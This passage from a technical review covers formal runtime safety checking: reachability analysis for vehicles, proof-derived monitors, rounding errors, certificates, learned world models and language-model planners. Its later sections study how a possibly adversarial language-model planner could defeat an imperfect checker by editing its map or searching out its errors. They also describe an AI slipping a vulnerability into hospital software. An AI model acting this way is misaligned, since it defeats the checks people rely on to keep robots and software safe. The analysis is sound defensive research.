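In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff describe a checker that starts with a coarse model, which gives a quick, conservative result, and refines the model while time remains. The coarse model over-approximates what other road users can do, so a plan that passes with it needs no further check. The only error an interruption can cause is the rejection of a safe plan.

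### Tests on a Cadillac and a BMW

Althoff and Dolan drove a double lane change 27 times at 7.5 m/s on a former steel production site in Pittsburgh, 14 times over potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface. The obstacle in the car's lane and two other vehicles existed only in software, so that a failure could not cause a real crash. They considered three situations:

- An oncoming vehicle is 110 to 120 m away. The checker accepts the manoeuvre around the obstacle.
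- The oncoming vehicle is only 85 to 95 m away. The checker rejects the manoeuvre, and the car follows its previous plan to stop behind the obstacle.
- The oncoming vehicle starts far enough away but leaves its lane after 5.9 seconds. The checker stops assuming that this vehicle keeps to its lane, and verifies a new braking manoeuvre that brings the car to a standstill before the other vehicle could reach it.

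If a child steps into the road, the checker must return a verdict within about 0.1 seconds. Their program was too slow, so they proposed storing verified evasive manoeuvres in advance.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable trajectory, assuming that other road users will do what is most likely. Their program then finds the last moment at which the car can still stay safe whatever the others legally do, and attaches a fallback there. The table shows three of the experiments.

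| Situation | Fallback | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberately erratic planner drives towards a foam car | Brake to a standstill | 13 ms |
| A simulated car cuts in and brakes hard | Swerve onto the shoulder | 26 ms |
| A pedestrian walks into the lane at 1.5 m/s | Swerve into the next lane, then stop | 23 ms |

The car avoided a collision in all 127 runs. The computation times are more than a hundred times shorter than those for the Cadillac, but the two programs compute different things. Almost all of Althoff and Dolan's 4.2 seconds went to computing the set of positions that their own car might reach under disturbances. Predicting the other vehicles took a few hundredths of a second. Pek and Althoff mention two ways to account for their own car's tracking errors, enlarging the obstacles or computing the car's reachable set, but study neither.

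They also measured how often the method would intervene. A person drove the BMW four times along a 17 km route near Munich, and the program later checked the recorded driving. In the drive with the most interventions, it verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations and would have triggered a fallback in the other 101. From the percentages they report, 47 of these interventions were justified, mostly because the driver followed too closely or the sensors' picture was too uncertain. The other 54 were false rejections:

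| Cause of the false rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| The prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 |
| The optimisation solver failed to find a fallback that existed | 14 |
| A vehicle left the mapped area, so the program assumed it could go anywhere | 7 |

If all the accepted situations were safe, the false rejection rate was about 0.9%. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. This is a good result for dense traffic, but recordings cannot show how drivers behind the car would have reacted to the braking.

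### Testing the bound at every step

All these guarantees lapse when a disturbance leaves W. The system can test for this after each step by comparing the measured state with the nominal prediction:

w(k) = x(k+1) − f(x(k), u(k)).

If w(k) lies outside W, the observed step is impossible under the model. Suppose the cart is at 2.05 m, receives a command to move 1 m and ends up at 3.20 m. Its error of 0.15 m exceeds the bound of 0.1 m, even though the cart may still be far from any wall.

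If each position reading may be off by 1 cm, the computed disturbance may be off by 2 cm. With a bound of 0.10 m, a computed value above 0.12 m proves a breach, a value below 0.08 m rules one out, and anything between is undecided. A cautious monitor treats undecided values as breaches. More generally, if the model can multiply the distance between two states by up to L, a reading error of s makes the computed disturbance uncertain by up to (1 + L)s.

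Some faults cancel out of the calculation. If the cart's sensor always reads 0.5 m too low, both positions shift by the same amount and the computed error is correct. The monitor raises no alarm, but the cart is 0.5 m closer to the wall than the checker calculates. Detecting this fault requires a second sensor or a landmark at a known position.

Occasional breaches of the bounds are likely even when nothing is broken. Althoff and Dolan set the bounds for the Cadillac's position and heading sensors at three standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of readings if the errors follow a normal distribution. At that rate, there is about a 24% chance that at least one of 100 independent readings of one quantity falls outside its bounds. Their disturbance bounds were also provisional, as they proposed to estimate the disturbances in extensive test drives and enlarge each interval of W whenever a value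 fell outside it.

The same search for breaches can begin on a simulator. In the paper on low-order models, Althoff and Dolan simulated a detailed car model with 28 state variables. They used random trees of simulated manoeuvres to look for states outside the reachable set of the six-variable model used for checking. If intensive testing finds no such state, they assume that the simple model contains the detailed one.

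### Deriving the monitor from a proof

A monitor written by hand may leave out a condition that the safety proof depends on. For example, the proof for the cart and the wall covers only the cart's positions at the ends of steps, which is enough as long as the cart never rolls backwards. A monitor that tests only w(k) could miss a cart that touches the wall and bounces back before the next reading.

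Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, introduced a method of the same name that derives the monitor from the model that the proof is about. The method uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. The safety proof establishes

A → [α*] S,

where the program α describes one round of control and motion. The formula means that if A holds at the start, S holds after any number of rounds.

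*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains how the monitor follows from this model. ModelPlex starts with the condition

⟨α⟩ (x⁺ = x),

which is true if at least one run of α leads from the previous state to the newly observed state x⁺. The prover then simplifies this condition until it contains only arithmetic. For the cart, α moves the position from x to x + u + w for some w between −0.1 and 0.1. The condition becomes "there is a w in that range with x⁺ = x + u + w", and without the unknown w it reads

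−0.1 ≤ x⁺ − x − u ≤ 0.1.

This is the same test as before, but each simplification is now a proof step. If every observed transition passes, the observed run is one of the runs of α*, so S holds throughout. The 2018 paper extends the method to systems whose sensors show only part of the state.

ModelPlex also monitors the controller, and it can check a command before it takes effect. In the wall example, the controller may coast for another half second only if the gap exceeds 18.9 m. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares these monitors to the older Simplex approach, which also guards an unverified controller. ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitor is correct and a test of the whole model, including its physics.

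### Braking after the bound has failed

The test on w(k) detects a breach only after it has happened. Suppose the checker accepted the coasting plan with the car 20 m from the wall, assuming a push of at most 1 m/s², but the real push is 2 m/s². If the monitor detects the breach after 0.1 seconds and the car brakes at once, it stops within 18.4 m. If detection takes 0.5 seconds, the car needs 25.4 m to stop and hits the wall.

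The push may also rise to 2 m/s² just as the car begins to brake at 10.5 m/s. The car then needs 18.4 m to stop but has only 14.9 m left. An alarm can't help at this point because the car is already braking as hard as it can.

The fallback therefore has to be safe for a wider disturbance set than the driving part. If the checker allows for 1 m/s² during normal driving, a 0.1-second delay in detecting a breach, and 2 m/s² from the breach onwards, it requires a gap of 23.9 m instead of 18.9 m. Allowing for 2 m/s² throughout would require 25.4 m. In this example, the monitor reduces the required gap by only 1.5 m, because the car covers most of the distance while braking. The reduction should be larger when the driving part is long or the wider set is needed only for a short, simple fallback.

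The wider set uses a more cautious bound, but the check still assumes that disturbances stay within it, so a push above 2 m/s² can still make the car's plan fail.

### Rounding errors

The soundness proofs for intervals and zonotopes assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers with about 16 significant digits. Suppose a cart may deviate by up to 0.1 m in each of ten steps, and an obstacle begins exactly 1 m beyond the cart's planned position. The cart can touch the obstacle, so the checker should reject the plan. In double-precision arithmetic, however, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999, which is less than 1, so the checker accepts the plan.

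An error that small would never matter on a real floor, but rounding can also cause large ones. A point in Munich has a northward map coordinate of about 5,330,000 m. In single precision, which stores about seven digits, adjacent numbers of this size are half a metre apart. If a car moves north by 0.2 m per step, the program adds 0.2 to the coordinate and rounds the sum back to the original value. After 50 steps, the computed set is still at its starting position, 10 m behind the car.

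Outward rounding restores soundness. After every operation, the program rounds the lower limit of an interval down and the upper limit up to the next number it can store. Constants also need outward rounding, because the stored value of 0.3, for instance, is slightly below 0.3. In the ten-step example, the upper limit is then 1 or just above, and the checker rejects the plan. For the car in Munich, the upper limit rises by half a metre per step, so the set again contains the car but is 25 m long after 50 steps. Double precision reduces the spacing between storable numbers to about a billionth of a metre, which makes the extra width negligible.

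For a zonotope, the program has to bound the rounding error in each coordinate of the centre and the generators, because there are no upper and lower limits to round. It must then add a small box that covers this error, as it does for the linearisation error.

In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) object that current reachability tools compute with finite precision and give no end-to-end guarantee that rounding has not hidden a violation. They add that developers tune the numerical code for speed, which makes it very laborious to prove correct. The second problem is probably more serious in practice, because rounding in double precision usually shifts a set by far less than a millimetre, while a wrong sign in the code can shift it by metres.

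### Proving the program correct

One remedy is to prove the whole algorithm correct in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In 2015, Fabian Immler used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to do this for a program that computes reachable sets of differential equations with affine arithmetic. In 2018, Albert Rizaldi and colleagues, including Immler and Althoff, used it to verify a vehicle motion planner that joins prepared manoeuvres together. They proved that rounding cannot invalidate the planner's results and that its plans meet a formal specification. The planner's correctness still depends on the models of the car and its surroundings.

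Nobody appears to have formally verified the fast general-purpose zonotope reachability tools that engineers use. Hellwig and colleagues write that nobody has verified any zonotope reachability tool. That seems too strong if it includes Immler's verified program, which uses affine arithmetic and so describes the same sets as zonotopes.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend a safety proof from the model to the program that runs on the robot. They prove the model safe in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, and derive monitors from the model. The program uses interval arithmetic in place of exact real numbers, so they also prove that arithmetic correct in Isabelle/HOL. The remaining assumption about the robot is that its surroundings behave as modelled, which the monitors test during operation. They ran the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary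 robot hardware.

*Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a summary of the project, reports that the researchers built a separate, verified checker for proofs exported from KeYmaera X, because a proof is only as reliable as the program that checked it. They still have to trust the core of the proof assistants, the processor and the sensors.

### Checking a certificate instead

The alternative is to leave the fast program unverified and prove each of its results. The fast program supplies a certificate, extra data that makes the result easy to confirm, and a small verified program checks it. If an error in the fast program causes the certificate to fail this check, the small program rejects the result.

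Hellwig and colleagues apply this to control envelopes. An envelope lists, for each state, the control inputs that a controller may choose. A numerical tool computes a set of states and an envelope with three properties:

- Every permitted input is within the system's physical limits.
- Between two control updates, the system never leaves the safe states.
- At the next update, it is back inside the set.

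A proof in differential dynamic logic shows that these properties keep the system safe for any number of updates. KeYmaera X must then confirm them for the particular set, which requires proving that one zonotope lies inside another. Its general method for real arithmetic is too slow for this in high dimensions.

A witness makes the proof short. To show that ⟨c₁, G₁⟩ lies inside ⟨c₂, G₂⟩, it is enough to find a matrix Γ and a vector γ with

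G₁ = G₂Γ and c₁ − c₂ = G₂γ,

such that in every row i, the absolute values of γᵢ and of the entries of Γ add up to at most 1. Any point of the inner zonotope has the form c₁ + G₁β, which equals c₂ + G₂(γ + Γβ). The row condition keeps every entry of γ + Γβ between −1 and 1, so the point also lies in the outer zonotope.

For example, take a diamond with generators (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) inside the square with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), both centred at zero. Here γ is zero, and Γ has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so the absolute values in each row add up to exactly 1. Finding Γ generally takes an optimisation solver, but checking it takes only multiplications and additions. The solver can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic because a bad candidate fails the check. Rounded numbers rarely satisfy the two equations exactly, so a practical check must confirm that the remaining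 slack covers the mismatch. Hellwig and colleagues extend a known theorem of this kind. They use a numerical program to search for the witness and KeYmaera X to validate it.

The same idea could certify a single plan. The certificate would contain the sets S(0) to S(N), a witness that each set contains everything the model can reach from the one before, and a hyperplane separating each set from each obstacle. Checking that a zonotope lies on one side of a hyperplane takes one sum over its generators. For a nonlinear model, the small program would also have to recompute the linearisation errors, which would make it larger.

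A certificate check has to run for every result, while a verified algorithm needs its proof only once. But with certificates, developers can rewrite the fast program without repeating any proof, and a verified algorithm may run more slowly because its code has to stay simple enough to reason about. Certificates therefore look like the better choice for a checker that changes often. The approach is still young, and the system that Hellwig and colleagues formalise has no separate disturbance term, so checking against a bounded W would require extending it. Althoff and Dolan had dismissed theorem proving for use on the road because it needed human help. A certificate that a program can find and check by itself removes part of that objection.

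Neither kind of proof detects a mistake in the specification, such as a wall entered from an out-of-date map.

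## Does the method extend to learned world models and language-model planners?

Sliding a fried egg off a spatula onto a plate is hard to describe with equations. The outcome depends on the egg's mass and the oil on the spatula, which a camera does not measure, and the egg's state can't be described with a few numbers, as the cart's can with position and speed. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) studies this task using a world model learned from camera recordings.

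Such a model has two main parts. An encoder network turns camera images into a code, a list of numbers that researchers call a latent state. A dynamics network takes a code and an action and predicts the next code, usually as a probability distribution. In the egg task, each code has 544 numbers.

Checking a plan requires a disturbance set, and it is unclear what that set should be for codes. An error of 0.1 m in the cart's position has a physical meaning, but adding 0.1 to one number in a code has no known physical meaning. A code close to the predicted one may correspond to a scene that could not happen next, while two real possibilities, such as the egg landing the right way up or upside down, may have codes far apart. The dynamics network may also give high probability to codes unlike any in its training data. If the disturbance set includes codes for impossible scenes, the checker finds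 failures that could never happen.

The unsafe set has the same problem, because nobody can write down which codes show an egg lying on the table. Seo and Bajcsy labelled the failures frame by frame in 900 runs in which a person steered the arm, then trained a classifier on those runs to identify such codes.

The soundness argument carries over only if two conditions hold. Let E(x) be the code of a real scene x, and let F(z, u) be the set of codes that the model allows after code z and action u.

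1. Whenever the real system can go from x to x' under the action u, E(x') lies in F(E(x), u).
2. Whenever x is a failure, the classifier marks E(x) as unsafe.

If both conditions hold, the codes of any real run form a run that the model allows, so a plan that keeps every allowed run away from the codes marked unsafe also keeps the real system away from failure. The first condition is simulation conformance with codes in place of measured states. Training a network to predict well on average does not establish either condition.

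### LUCID's uncertainty set

Seo and Bajcsy call their method LUCID. Let p be the predicted distribution of the next code. A disturbance replaces p with another distribution q, which must satisfy

D(q ‖ p) ≤ ε and P(s(z') > c) ≤ α, with z' drawn from q.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Training the dynamics network also minimises it. The score s(z') comes from a separate network and is high for codes unlike the training data. The second condition therefore limits how often a disturbance may produce such codes.

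Suppose a code is a single number, p is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and q has the same spread but a mean shifted by m. Then D(q ‖ p) = m² / (2σ²), so the largest allowed shift is σ√(2ε). With ε = 2, this is 2σ. The disturbance can therefore move the prediction further where σ is larger, which is sensible as long as the model does not assign a small σ to a wrong prediction.

Seo and Bajcsy set ε and c by conformal prediction on held-out runs. They then train three networks for the Hamilton-Jacobi game. One outputs actions, another outputs the disturbance, and the third estimates the safety value. During operation, the estimated value serves as a least-restrictive filter for any other controller.

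### False alarms and misses

Seo and Bajcsy compared LUCID's safety values with the true ones using a simulated car that drives at 1 m/s and must avoid a disc with a radius of 0.25 m. The world model receives only images of the scene. In one version, the disturbance can reverse the steering at any step. In the other, it pushes the car at up to 0.3 m/s along each axis. The researchers knew the car's equations, so they could compute the true safe states on a grid.

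A false alarm is a safe state that the learned value marks as unsafe, and a miss is an unsafe state that it marks as safe. The table shows how often each occurred when the researchers changed the uncertainty set.

| Uncertainty set | False alarms, reversed steering | Misses, reversed steering | False alarms, pushes | Misses, pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| No limit on unfamiliar codes | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
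| ε halved | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| ε doubled | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary distance between codes | 79.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 25.0% |
| No disturbance | 0.6% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 33.7% |

Larger sets produce fewer misses and more false alarms, as they would for the cart, but the trade-off is much steeper here. Doubling ε raised the false-alarm rate under pushes from 2.3% to 73.3%, whereas doubling the cart's error bound only made its last interval about twice as wide. Using ordinary distance flagged far too many safe states in one version of the task and missed a quarter of the unsafe states in the other.

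LUCID had the best balance of these sets, but it still missed 6.6% of the unsafe states in a small problem with known physics. In closed-loop tests on 1,000 action sequences, half of which would fail under the worst disturbance, the car failed in 3.8% of runs with reversed steering and 2.1% with pushes. With a filter that ignored disturbances, it failed in 11.4% and 21.8% of runs, respectively.

### Sliding blocks and fried eggs

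In a second simulation, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot couldn't observe them. The researchers replayed 100 successful runs steered by a person, each under 20 physics settings. Without a filter, 10 of the 100 runs avoided failure in all 20 settings, compared with 11 with a filter that ignored disturbances and 77 with LUCID.

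Removing the limit on unfamiliar codes raised it further, to 90, but this filter prevented failures mostly by keeping the arm from completing the task. The arm completed it in only 5% of replays, compared with 34% with LUCID and 33% without a filter.

LUCID also helped when the researchers fixed the physics, so that the only uncertainty came from the images and the learned model. With one controller, the failure rate was 56% without a filter, 39% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 18% with LUCID.

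For the egg task, Seo and Bajcsy varied the spatula's friction by leaving it bare or covering it with Scotch tape or heavy-duty tape. They replayed 50 recorded runs, 30 of which had originally failed, on all three surfaces. In hardware tests of the safety filter, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

They also used the world model to choose between plans. A pretrained robot policy proposed eight short action sequences, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted outcome. When the researchers judged each sequence by its worst allowed outcome instead of its nominal one, the robot succeeded in 14 of 20 trials (70%), up from 7 of 20 (35%). If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

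### Why LUCID's safety value is not a sound bound

Seo and Bajcsy prove that the exact solution of their game never overestimates safety if the uncertainty set contains the real dynamics of the codes. They acknowledge that LUCID lacks this guarantee because calibration makes containment only probable and the trained networks only approximate the solution.

The approximation seems the more basic problem. An imprecise zonotope calculation encloses too much, which can only cause false rejections. LUCID instead trains a network to search for the worst disturbance. If the search misses it, the safety value is too high and the filter may allow a dangerous action. Like simulation, LUCID can find failures but can't rule them out. Seo and Bajcsy note that their training need not converge to the game's solution and that the disturbance network covers only a restricted class of disturbances.

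Containment is also uncertain. The egg model was calibrated on 50 held-out runs, which cannot give a finite conformal bound with guaranteed coverage above 50/51, or about 98%, of new runs. Even that figure applies only to runs like the calibration runs, and the filter changes what the robot does, so new runs may differ. The model also cannot predict an outcome it never learned to represent, so if no egg stuck to the spatula in the training data, the search is unlikely to find that case. The proof takes the failure classifier as given, so it does not cover a dropped egg that the classifier fails to recognise.

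### Computing tubes around codes

A few months earlier, *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) took an approach closer to the checks for the cart. Its planner, SLS², computes a reachable tube around a planned sequence of codes, assuming that a feedback controller corrects deviations. It then requires that a classifier mark every code in the tube as safe.

The disturbance is the difference e between the real next code and the predicted one. A network estimates a matrix Σ that describes which errors are likely for each code and action, and the error set contains every e with

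eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e ≤ q.

Conformal prediction on held-out transitions sets q. The tube must also stay inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration codes, which keeps the planner away from unfamiliar ones. The researchers make the classifier cautious by raising its threshold until only a chosen small share of held-out images that violate the constraint still pass.

Their theorem says that the codes and controls stay inside the tubes for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. It has three main assumptions:

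- Prediction errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors.
- The error sets that the planner uses contain the error sets at the codes the system really visits.
- The controller keeps the linearised system inside the tubes for every allowed disturbance.

The optimisation problem has no term for the error from linearising the network. A zonotope check with conservative linearisation would add one. The theorem also covers only the codes, so the probability of a real collision must include the classifier's mistakes.

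The table shows how often different planners satisfied the constraint in two simulated tasks, each with 35 combinations of start and goal. In the first, an arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. In the second, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle.

| Planner | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 94% | 100% |
| Same constraints, no tubes | 31% | 69% |
| Earlier Hamilton-Jacobi filter for codes | 0% | 37% |
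| No safety constraints | 0% | 54% |

Adding the tubes made a large difference and increased the computing time for the rope only from about 0.60 to 0.65 seconds per step. SLS² reached the goal in 89% of the rope tasks, compared with 100% for the planner without constraints. The Hamilton-Jacobi filter in the table is a predecessor of LUCID that ignores disturbances. Neither paper compares LUCID with SLS².

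The safety results come from simulation. Nath and colleagues also had two real robot arms stretch a rope into the shape in a goal image, but they used the planner without tubes in that test.

### Sound bounds on a neural network

Checks on neural-network models can still be made to err on the side of caution. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes DiffReach, a tool that computes a set containing everything a network can predict from a given set of states. DiffReach builds on CROWN, an existing method that bounds a network's output between two linear functions, one below and one above. DiffReach requires both functions to have the same slope, so the result is a single linear function plus an interval.

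This form can also be the input to the next step, so the tool can keep the relationships between state variables. Some earlier tools lost these relationships by enclosing the set in a box before passing it to the network.

In a test on six simulated quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, DiffReach computed reachable sets for 100 steps in 0.2 seconds on a graphics card. The sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as those found from 100,000 samples. Samples can only underestimate the true width, so the real excess was probably smaller. The method did less well on a ten-joint arm, where it computed a region for the hand measuring 0.84 by 1.23, compared with 0.48 by 0.63 from samples. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the computed region to 0.74 by 0.90.

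Long plans remain difficult. When Shen and Chou made the horizon five times longer for a quadrotor with a neural controller, 42% of the computed tubes became infinitely large. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced this to 24%.

They also trained networks to be easier to check by adding a penalty for large reachable sets. This made the sets much tighter and the predictions only slightly worse. Since more accurate networks can otherwise be harder to verify, the penalty may be worth the small loss in accuracy.

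Shen and Chou state that DiffReach's guarantees apply to the learned dynamics. The method does not establish that the network predicts the real world accurately, and they suggest adding calibrated bounds on the model's error. Their planner also only penalizes contact between the reachable set and an obstacle, so the plan with the lowest penalty might still be unsafe. A checker would need a separate test that rejects such plans. In their hardware demonstration, a robot arm pushed a T-shaped block while replanning about ten times a second, but they describe the evaluation as qualitative.

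| Method | State | How it finds the worst case | Error between network and reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | Code for images | Trained search, which may miss it | Calibrated on held-out runs |
| SLS² | Code for images | Tube from a linearised network | Calibrated on held-out transitions |
| DiffReach | Physical quantities in the tests | Sound enclosure of the network's outputs | Not included |

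A natural next step would be to combine DiffReach's enclosures with calibrated error sets for codes, though the guarantee would still be probabilistic. The sets might also become too wide to use, because the egg model's 544 numbers are far more than the 72 variables in the largest DiffReach test.

### When a language model writes the plan

A language model can be the planner even if the world model is an ordinary one. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) had a language model steer a robot to a goal. The language model receives a text prompt with the robot's current state and returns a sequence of control actions. If an obstacle is within a fixed distance, a safety layer computes the reachable sets for these actions. If any of these sets touches an obstacle, the program tries to adjust the plan by gradient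 descent. If it finds no safe version within one time step, the robot falls back on its previous safe plan. Otherwise, the robot carries out the first action and the language model generates a new plan.

Plans are checked only when the robot is within a set distance of an obstacle, so that distance must be greater than the distance the robot can travel before it stops, with an allowance for errors. A robot that moves at 1 m/s, carries out each action for half a second and brakes at 1 m/s² can travel 1 m before it stops.

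The safety layer has no equations of motion, so it fits a linear model to recorded transitions around each planned action. It then enlarges the predicted set by adding an interval that covers the differences between the recorded transitions and the linear model, a zonotope for noise, and a margin of Lδ/2 for states between the recorded ones. L limits how quickly the dynamics can change, and every state and action has a recorded neighbour within distance δ.

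The guarantee assumes that the noise stays within a known set and that the robot responds the same way wherever it is. The robot must also be able to brake to a stop within a fixed number of steps. Obstacles must stand still, and the robot must sense all of them instantly.

Hafez and colleagues tested the framework in simulations and real experiments. They estimated L from the recorded data and assumed they had enough to bound it. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because data can't prove an estimate of L, only refute it, as with ForeReach's slope limit.

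### Why the planner's reasoning does not matter

The soundness proof makes no assumption about the planner, so it also holds when the planner is a language model. Hafez and colleagues cite research in which small adversarial changes to prompts or sensor data reduced the performance of systems controlled by language models by 19–29%. A manipulated prompt may lead the model to propose worse plans, so the robot may stop more often or never reach its goal. But a sound checker still rejects dangerous plans, even from a language model that is trying to cause a crash, because the checker does not read the prompt.

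This requires the checker to examine the commands the robot will carry out. If the language model writes "move forward gently" and another program turns this into motor commands, the check has to come after that translation.

The planner must also have no other way to affect the check's result. Suppose a language model can edit the cart's map and moves the wall from 5.8 to 6.8 m. With an error bound of 0.2 m, the cart could travel as far as 6.05 m, so the checker would now accept the plan it had correctly rejected. The planner must therefore be unable to alter the map, the disturbance set, the sensors or the checker's code.

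A checker that is only usually right also loses its independence from the planner, because the planner's search can find the checker's errors, just as it can defeat a conformal bound. LUCID's miss rate for the car under pushes was 6.6%. If a checker wrongly accepted unsafe plans at that rate and its mistakes were independent, a planner that submitted 20 unsafe plans would have about a 74% chance of getting at least one accepted. LUCID and SLS² may therefore make an ordinary robot policy safer but are weak protection against a planner that searches for their errors.

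### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the same division of labour to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches that give systems high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantees. Each approach needs three components: a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. For the cart, these are the position model with its error bound, the requirement to stop short of the wall, and the interval calculation.

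They call for models that over-approximate reality where this is feasible, and rank ways of modelling the world on a scale:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of basic physical laws |
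| 5 | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

A sound abstraction leaves out detail but still allows everything the detailed system can do. This is the same containment condition as for codes, except that physical laws take the place of the real system. The models behind LUCID and SLS² seem to belong at level 1, although calibration gives some evidence about their errors. A vehicle model with bounds that engineers have reviewed is closer to level 3. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to pursue this approach.

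### Can a cautious model recognise a dangerous action?

A robot's dangerous plans usually differ from its safe ones in where the robot goes, but many other tasks lack such a simple difference. Suppose an AI system writes two updates for a hospital's software. Both fix the same fault, but one also inserts a vulnerability. If the world model records only that each update changes 40 lines of the login program, it predicts the same set of outcomes for both, so the checker has to accept both or reject both.

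Making the model more cautious does not solve this. If the disturbance set leaves out attackers who exploit hidden vulnerabilities, the checker accepts B. If the set includes them, the checker rejects B, but it also rejects A and every other update that the model describes in the same way. Over-approximation is useful only when the model includes whatever makes B dangerous, and identifying it may be most of the problem.

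For software, one reply is that a much more detailed model already exists in the formal definition of the programming language, which determines what a program does for every input. A checker could require each update to come with a proof that, for example, nobody can log in without a valid password. Update B would fail if its vulnerability broke one of the required properties. But someone has to list those properties, and an attacker may use effects that the language definition leaves out, such as how long the program takes to respond.

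Another reply is to restrict guaranteed systems to tasks whose effects pass through a few quantities that engineers can model, such as the motion of an arm or the power flowing through a grid. The checker then doesn't need a model of everything the AI system might know or intend. This seems a good answer for machines with narrow jobs, but it is much less convincing for a general assistant that writes software and advises people, because the assistant's outputs can cause harm in ways that nobody has modeled.
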